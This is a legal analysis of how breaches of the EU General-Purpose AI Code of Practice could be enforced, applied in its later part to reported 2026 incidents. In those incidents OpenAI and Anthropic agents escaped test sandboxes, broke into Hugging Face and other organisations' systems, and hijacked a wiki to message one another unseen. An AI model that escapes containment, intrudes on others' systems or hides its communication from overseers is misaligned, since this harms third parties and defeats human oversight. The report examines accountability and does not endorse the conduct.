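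Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting infringements of the AI Act. It covers reports of conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the relevant EU rules. An employee who reports a broken commitment should therefore explain which duty under the Act the commitment serves. A report about a deadline found only in the Code would be less clearly protected.

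The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. A broken commitment is relevant only as evidence of one of these. For example, neglecting promised cybersecurity measures could justify an alert if it left a dangerous model's weights exposed to theft, but replying late to a customer would not. Outsiders can send the panel evidence but cannot require it to act.

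#### Rightsholders

Of these routes, only the one in the Copyright chapter is designed for complaints about breaches of the Code itself. In Measure 1.5, signatories promise to name a contact for rightsholders and to accept complaints that they have broken the chapter's commitments. They also promise to handle each complaint diligently and within a reasonable time, unless it is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

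Each signatory judges complaints against itself, which weakens the measure. The measure also sets no deadline in days and doesn't provide for compensation or an appeal. A complaint can still be useful, because a signatory that ignores it has broken another commitment and can no longer say it was unaware of the problem.

The novelist can also sue for copyright infringement in a national court. The Code would not settle whether the copying was lawful, since it states that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

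### Does consumer law treat the Code as a "code of conduct"?

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (European Union, *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2005) provides in Article 6(2)(b) that a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct. The AI Act does not displace this rule, because its Article 2(9) leaves EU consumer protection law unaffected.

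The Directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that no member state has made compulsory through legislation or an administrative measure. Such a code must define how traders who "undertake to be bound" by it behave in relation to particular commercial practices or business sectors. The Code probably fits this definition because it is a set of rules for a business sector and no member state requires companies to sign it.

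A provider could object that the Code is too official to count as a code of conduct under the Directive, since the Commission organised the drafting and found the result adequate. A similar question arose in *Bankia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)*, 2018). Borrowers facing repossession argued that their bank had to follow a code of good banking practice and accept their home in settlement of the debt. That code was part of a Spanish decree, and *Opinion of Advocate General Wahl* (Wahl, 2018) explains that banks joined voluntarily but then had to follow it. The bank and the Spanish government denied that it was a code of conduct under the Directive, and the Court said that this was not for it to decide. The AI Code is easier to classify as one, because no law makes it compulsory for companies that sign.

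A better objection concerns the Code's purpose. Recital 20 of the Directive describes codes as a way for traders to apply the Directive's principles, which concern the fair treatment of consumers. The first aim in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025) is to guide companies in demonstrating compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. A provider might argue that a safety framework it sends to the AI Office is unrelated to selling subscriptions. However, the Directive's definition does not require a code to be about consumers.

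Signatories can undertake to be bound even though they are free to withdraw. They "commit" to the measures, and a company can be bound by a promise for as long as it remains a signatory.

### Testing two commitments

Suppose a signatory sells a chatbot to private individuals and its sign-up page says, "We follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice." Two commitments in the Copyright chapter show how the Directive's conditions would apply.

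| Condition | Crawlers follow robots.txt (Measure 1.3) | Safeguards against outputs that unlawfully copy protected works (Measure 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment is firm | Yes | Partly; the safeguards need only be "appropriate and proportionate" |
| Someone can verify it | Yes, for example from a website's access logs | Only in clear cases, such as having no safeguards |
| The company says it is bound | Yes, on the sign-up page | Yes, on the sign-up page |
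| The breach would affect a purchase | Unlikely for most consumers | More likely, especially for people who publish what the chatbot writes |

Pavillon (2012) writes in *The Interplay Between the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and Codes of Conduct* that the line between firm and aspirational commitments is blurred. A court could reasonably treat Measure 1.4 as a firm promise to have some safeguards, but not as a promise that they will always work, so one copied poem in a chatbot's answer would be weak evidence of a breach.

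The claim must also appear in a commercial practice, one directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The sign-up page is an obvious example. A company's entry on the Commission's list of signatories is not, and recital 7 excludes communications aimed at investors, such as annual reports. A blog post about AI policy would be borderline.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A court would consider an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant, and who would rarely choose a chatbot because of how its crawlers behave. The condition might be met if the company marketed the chatbot to amateur writers as a tool that respects authors, because the court would then consider the average member of that group. Professional writers who buy it for work would not count as consumers.

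This makes the rule a poor fit for much of the Code. The easiest commitments to verify include deadlines for sending documents to the AI Office, but hardly any consumers know about these deadlines. Consumers are more likely to care whether a company keeps its model's risks acceptable, which is much harder to verify. If a breach would affect purchases, though, the company cannot necessarily excuse it as an honest mistake because, as Pavillon notes, the rule is not limited to deliberate breaches.

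If a court decided that the Code was not a code of conduct, a claimant could turn to Article 6(1). It prohibits false or deceptive information about, among other things, "the extent of the trader's commitments", if the information is likely to affect a purchase. The sign-up page could breach this rule whatever the Code's legal status.

#### What a court can order

Member states must allow people and organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, to challenge unfair practices before a court or an authority. A rival could therefore act against a signatory that advertised its commitments but did not keep them. The court or authority can order the practice to stop without proof that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. It can also require the company to provide evidence for its factual claims, and treat them as false if the evidence is insufficient. That would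 help a consumer group that could not inspect the company's safeguards.

However, the signatory could probably comply with such an order by deleting the sentence from its sign-up page. The Directive punishes companies for misleading consumers about the Code but does not require them to follow it. In *Bankia*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that member states need not make codes of conduct legally binding or attach direct consequences to a breach alone. *National courts are not obliged to review unfair practices* (2018), a commentary on the judgment, criticised it for undermining codes and leaving gaps in consumer protection.

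An EU amendment that has applied since May 2022 strengthened individual rights by requiring that consumers harmed by an unfair practice have access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. A subscriber would still have to show some harm, which would be difficult if the chatbot worked well and the only problem was how the company had collected its training data. The amendment also requires that, when national authorities act together in a major cross-border case, the maximum fine be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the member states concerned.

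#### Falsely claiming to have signed

The Directive bans some claims without requiring proof that they affected purchases, including falsely claiming to be a signatory to a code of conduct. If the Code counts as a code of conduct, a company that withdrew from it but still called itself a signatory on its sales page would break this rule. A company that broke its commitments but remained a signatory could still call itself one without breaking the rule.

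A company that has signed only one chapter is harder to classify. Its claim "We have signed the Code" would be partly true, so a court might prefer to ask whether the claim misled consumers about the extent of the company's commitments. The company's safest course would be to name the chapter it signed.

It is also always unfair to claim falsely that a public body has approved a product. The Commission found the Code adequate without assessing any signatory's model. A signatory that advertised its chatbot as "approved by the Commission" would therefore be making a false claim, though it could be true that the chatbot "follows a code the Commission found adequate".

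### When a contract mentions the Code

Customers have a much stronger claim if their contract obliges the provider to follow the Code. National contract law then determines the remedy. A software company whose contract repeated the 14-day limit could claim damages for a reply on day 20 without proving an infringement of the AI Act. It would still have to prove its loss, for example from postponing a product launch, and the contract might limit the provider's liability.

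A customer's protection depends heavily on how the contract is worded. "The provider is a signatory to the Code" may be true even while the provider is breaking its commitments. "The provider will comply with the Code" is a stronger promise, but it leaves open what happens if the provider withdraws or the AI Office updates the text. A careful customer would specify the 2025 version, copy the measures it relied on into the contract and require the provider to follow them for the length of the contract. The provider would then remain bound by those terms even if it withdrew from the Code.

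Without such a clause, business customers have fewer options. The company sent its signature to the AI Office rather than to them, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects only consumers. They could rely on the EU rules on misleading advertising to businesses, or on national law about false statements made before a contract.

Consumers may have another argument even if their contract does not mention the Code. EU law on digital services requires a service to have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect, taking the seller's public statements into account. The argument would work best for a promise about the service itself, such as its security, because late paperwork would not normally make a chatbot defective.

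### Could a breach prove negligence?

A person harmed by a model could use a broken commitment as evidence that the provider had been careless. National laws differ, but the claimant would usually have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The Code is relevant to what counts as reasonable care because many leading developers have accepted its measures as workable.

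Breaking a commitment does not prove that a company acted unreasonably, because codes often set higher standards than the law, as Pavillon observes of consumer codes. A court might also doubt whether a measure in the Safety and Security chapter was meant to protect the individual claimant, because the chapter addresses large-scale risks.

Proving causation will often be the greater obstacle. In the earlier example of the hospital tool that recommended the wrong dose, the signatory reported the death two weeks late, but the delay cannot have caused that death. If a second patient died during those two weeks, the family could argue that a prompt report would have led to a warning, but they would need evidence that the warning would have reached the hospital in time. The family would have a much stronger case on causation if the signatory had skipped a promised test that would have revealed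 the dosing error before release.

Claimants also have to obtain evidence. Safety frameworks and incident reports may be available only to the company and the AI Office, and claimants' access depends on national court procedure. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to help people bringing fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help some claimants because it covers software and does not require them to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a product defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Breaking a commitment in the Code would not trigger this presumption, because the Code is voluntary. A claimant might argue that a violation of Article 55 of the AI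 Act would, although whether that article sets product safety requirements is debatable.

### What Article 110 adds for consumer groups

Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive. That directive lets approved bodies, mostly consumer organisations, sue on behalf of many consumers to stop unlawful conduct or obtain redress such as compensation. Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the consolidated text on Eduverse.

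The Code is not on that list, so a consumer organisation could not sue over a broken commitment alone. It would have to show an infringement of the AI Act that harmed, or could harm, consumers' collective interests. Failing to reduce the risk of a model helping criminals empty bank accounts might qualify, but failing to give a software company documentation for the model probably would not. Article 110 also does not create a right to compensation, so consumers would need one under other EU or national law.

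A provider would probably object that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The organisation could reply that Article 110 lists the whole Act without excluding those rules, and that "exclusive" only stops national authorities from supervising the same companies. Both readings are plausible, and a national court could ask the Court of Justice to decide.

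Consumer organisations can avoid this dispute if the provider has advertised that it follows the Code. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive was on the list before the AI Act existed, so they can bring a collective action over the misleading claim without proving an infringement of the Act.

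## How do these rules apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents?

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's gained access to the systems of three organisations. Both companies have signed the whole Code, so these incidents will probably be the first to test how a broken commitment relates to a duty under the AI Act.

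No authority has found that either company broke the Code or infringed the Act. The public record raises questions about whether the companies kept several commitments. But the Commission would have more trouble showing that the Act covered the models at the time, and that any infringement continued after 2 August 2026.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. Anthropic published its own account on 30 July. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, published by Reuters the next day, reports that both companies had told the Commission before going public. Officials said they would see whether they needed "to follow up more formally", but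 they had no power to do so until 2 August.

The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how these companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

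The Commission also sent copyright requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Failing to publish a summary does not breach any commitment in the Code. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the figure of more than 30 for all the requests, but Euractiv's interview with Virkkunen gives it for the copyright requests.

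On 5 September OpenAI confirmed another incident. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company plans to do.

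In an October interview, Virkkunen first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, along with several unnamed Chinese companies (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, the new questions covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security.

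On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies". According to Stanciuc, this was still the case on 6 December.

The sources disagree about when the Commission first wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, while Mätzler dates the first formal requests to any provider to 24 August. The October news may partly have been the naming of companies that had already received letters. In a speech on 14 October, quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as in August. But Bloomberg's sources describe questions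 about the breaches. The Commission most likely sent a general request in August and specific questions about the incidents in the autumn, though it has not published the letters.

### Which commitments and duties are involved?

Three parts of the Safety and Security chapter are relevant, and each serves a duty in Article 55(1).

| Subject | In the Code | In the AI Act | What the Commission would have to prove |
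|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Commitments 2 to 5: identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them | Article 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level | The assessment or mitigation was inadequate |
| Security | Commitment 6: protect models against theft and unauthorised access | Article 55(1)(d): adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The protection of the model or its infrastructure was inadequate |
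| Incident reporting | Commitment 9: report serious incidents by fixed deadlines | Article 55(1)(c): report serious incidents without undue delay | The event was a serious incident and the report was unduly late |

#### Risk assessment

Even a careful company can have an accident, so an escape does not by itself prove that a company assessed its risks badly. The Commission would need to know what the company knew beforehand and how it acted on that knowledge.

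OpenAI has published some of this information. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* takes the following dates from the company's technical report. In late May, an internal team noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The breach of Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

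Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. If OpenAI had no record of reassessing the risks after the May discovery, the Commission could argue fairly easily that OpenAI had broken that promise. To establish an infringement, the Commission would also have to show that OpenAI's response fell short of what Article 55(1)(b) requires. OpenAI could answer that the signals look clearer now than they did in June. The broken commitment would then mainly help the Commission show negligence, because a company that has promised continuous assessment cannot easily say that nobody expected it to reconsider after an alert.

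The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed its incident to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, an outside company it had hired to help test its models. Article 55 places its duties on the provider, so hiring a tester does not transfer them. The Commission would probably ask what Anthropic had told Irregular about the test environment and whether anyone had checked it. A single misunderstanding despite sensible checks would be weak evidence of an infringement, but the evidence would be much stronger if nobody had checked.

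The Commission would also have to connect the incidents to a systemic risk at EU level. It has asked whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. The answer is useful but not decisive, because Article 55(1)(b) covers "possible" risks, and an agent that can break into a company outside the EU can probably break into one inside it.

#### Security

The security duty applies less clearly to these incidents. Article 55(1)(d) requires a provider to protect its model, for example from theft, but in these incidents other organisations needed protection from the model. A provider that contains its model poorly may still protect it adequately.

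The Code goes further than the Act's wording here. Its security measures cover insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage, and one listed safeguard is running models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments. A signatory with a badly built sandbox might therefore have broken Commitment 6 without violating Article 55(1)(d). The Commission would have a better argument against OpenAI under point (d) if it relied on the finding in the company's report that the agents also gained access to parts of OpenAI's own systems. Otherwise, it would do better to treat weak containment as a failure to mitigate risk under Article 55(1)(b).

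#### Incident reporting

The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI first realised this after Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, it had until 21 July to report. It told the Commission about the incident before going public on 21 July, so it may well have been in time, provided that its submission contained everything the Code requires in an initial report. If its staff knew earlier that agents had entered another organisation's systems, the deadline was earlier too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that the agents had also accessed other third parties' environments, so the Commission may want to know when OpenAI became aware of each case.

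Anthropic notified the affected companies on 27 July and told the Commission sometime before 30 July. Whether it met the deadline depends on when it discovered the intrusions.

For the Hugging Face breach, a missed deadline under the Code would help the Commission show that a delay was undue. The Code may not help with the wiki incident. The Next Web notes that nobody stole anything or has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applies, if any. The Commission could call the wiki takeover a serious cybersecurity breach, or argue that it seriously harmed the owner's property. If it was neither, OpenAI did not have to report it under the Code or the Act, and the report it filed was voluntary.

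If the takeover was a serious incident, OpenAI has two difficulties. First, Reuters reported that its leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly, though OpenAI may have told the Commission sooner. Second, outside researchers, not OpenAI's own monitoring, found the agents' activity. Article 55(1)(c) also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, and the Commission could argue that OpenAI failed to do so because it missed two months of activity on someone else's website.

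### Does the Act cover testing before release?

None of these arguments would lead to a fine if the AI Act did not apply to the testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exclusion.

Several experts think this settles the matter. According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reaches a similar conclusion about incident reporting. He considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before releasing a model.

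The Commission's side has offered at least three answers since September:

- The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case.
- In October an anonymous Commission official told Euronews that it would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.
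- In December people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

#### An escape as a market launch

The comparison with a virus is the weakest of the three as a legal argument. Under the Act, a company makes a model available when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not supply their agents to the organisations the agents broke into. Scannell is probably right that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

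The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became one of this kind when the agents reached real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That definition describes a planned trial, and these intrusions were unplanned.

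Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. A court might well sympathise, since Article 55 is meant to control such risks, but it would need a clear legal basis to uphold a fine.

#### Internal use

The Commission's argument about internal use has better support. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a company's own model from the duties only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

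OpenAI could reply that the same recital also excludes models that a company uses only for research before release, and that a recital cannot override Article 2(8). The result may depend on how the company was using the model. A model that writes code for a company's commercial products is much easier to bring within the Act than one that exists only for an experiment.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape.

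#### Risk assessment during research

The argument Bloomberg reported has a basis in Article 55(1)(b), which covers systemic risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use. Under Recital 114, providers should also evaluate these models before first placing them on the market. The duty would make little sense if a provider could ignore everything that happened before release.

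The most convincing way to reconcile this with Article 2(8) is to make the Act's application depend on whether the company releases the model. The Act does not regulate work on a model that is only a research project. Once the company places the model on the EU market, it must be able to show that it assessed and mitigated the model's risks, including those that became apparent during development. On this reading, an escape during testing would be important evidence about the model if the company later released it, but the Act would not apply if the model was never released.

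#### Which models were on the market?

OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. That is a good argument against applying Article 55 to that model. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available in Europe and that OpenAI has duties for it under the Act.

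OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, according to DW, so the model was probably not yet on the market when OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs in May and June. The Commission could still examine whether OpenAI took those signs into account when it released the model.

The Commission might also use the lifecycle test in its guidelines, which treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the research model came from the same run as a model already on the EU market, the Commission could argue that OpenAI was testing a model that was already on the market, and that Article 2(8) therefore does not apply. It could argue this even though OpenAI says it never released the research model. OpenAI could object that it would be odd to treat an experiment as released because a different version is on the market.

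The Commission would have to answer the same questions for each Claude model in Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic had already released one of them in the EU, the exemption for work "prior to" market placement would be very hard to invoke for that model.

### Could a company break the Code when the Act does not apply?

A signatory could probably breach its commitments before release, at least for a model that it intended to release. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks along the whole lifecycle, including development before release. A signatory that ignored a series of escapes while testing its next commercial model, then cancelled the launch, would struggle to claim that it had kept its commitments. Yet if Article 2(8) covered all of the work, the signatory would not have infringed the Act, and the Commission could not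 fine it for the conduct.

The signatory could object that the Code exists to demonstrate compliance with the Act and so cannot cover more than the Act does. The chapter applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research before release. This objection is strongest for a model the company never meant to release. It is weaker if the company's own Safety and Security Framework promises to control risks from internal testing, because signatories commit to implementing their frameworks.

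In either case, breaking a commitment cannot make the Act apply. The Commission could prove that a signatory had missed every deadline in Measure 9.3 and still lose if the model was outside the Act. The breach would have only indirect effects. The AI Office might trust the company less and ask whether the team that ignored the escapes also tests the models the company sells.

### What if the incidents ended before 2 August?

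Both intrusions and the agents' activity on the wiki took place before the Commission's power to fine began to apply. The Commission probably cannot fine a company for an infringement that ended before that date, so it would need to find one that continued past it.

Inadequate risk assessment is the most promising basis for a case. If a company's assessment of a released model was still inadequate in September, the infringement was continuing, and the July incident would be evidence of what the assessment had missed. The November questions about how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their practices fit this approach. A company that had fixed the problem by the end of July would have a strong defence. The same reasoning applies to security weaknesses.

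A late report is different, because the delay ends when the company reports. Both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before August, so any delay had probably ended by then, unless the Commission considers those first accounts too incomplete to count as reports.

The wiki report could be the exception. The agents were active in the spring, but whether OpenAI reported on time depends on when it learned of a serious incident and when it told the AI Office. If it learned in August and reported in September, the whole delay came after the power to fine began. The filing date therefore matters, but the Commission won't disclose it. The Commission would also have to show that the takeover was a serious incident and that it involved a model covered by the Act.

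The Commission also has options that do not depend on what happened in July. Under Article 93, it can request that models be restricted from the European market, a power that Scannell overlooked in telling MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict them. The Commission can also evaluate the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the EU now, whatever the status of the ones that escaped.

The companies' replies to the requests also came after 2 August, so the Commission could fine either company for a misleading answer, though there is no public evidence that either gave one.
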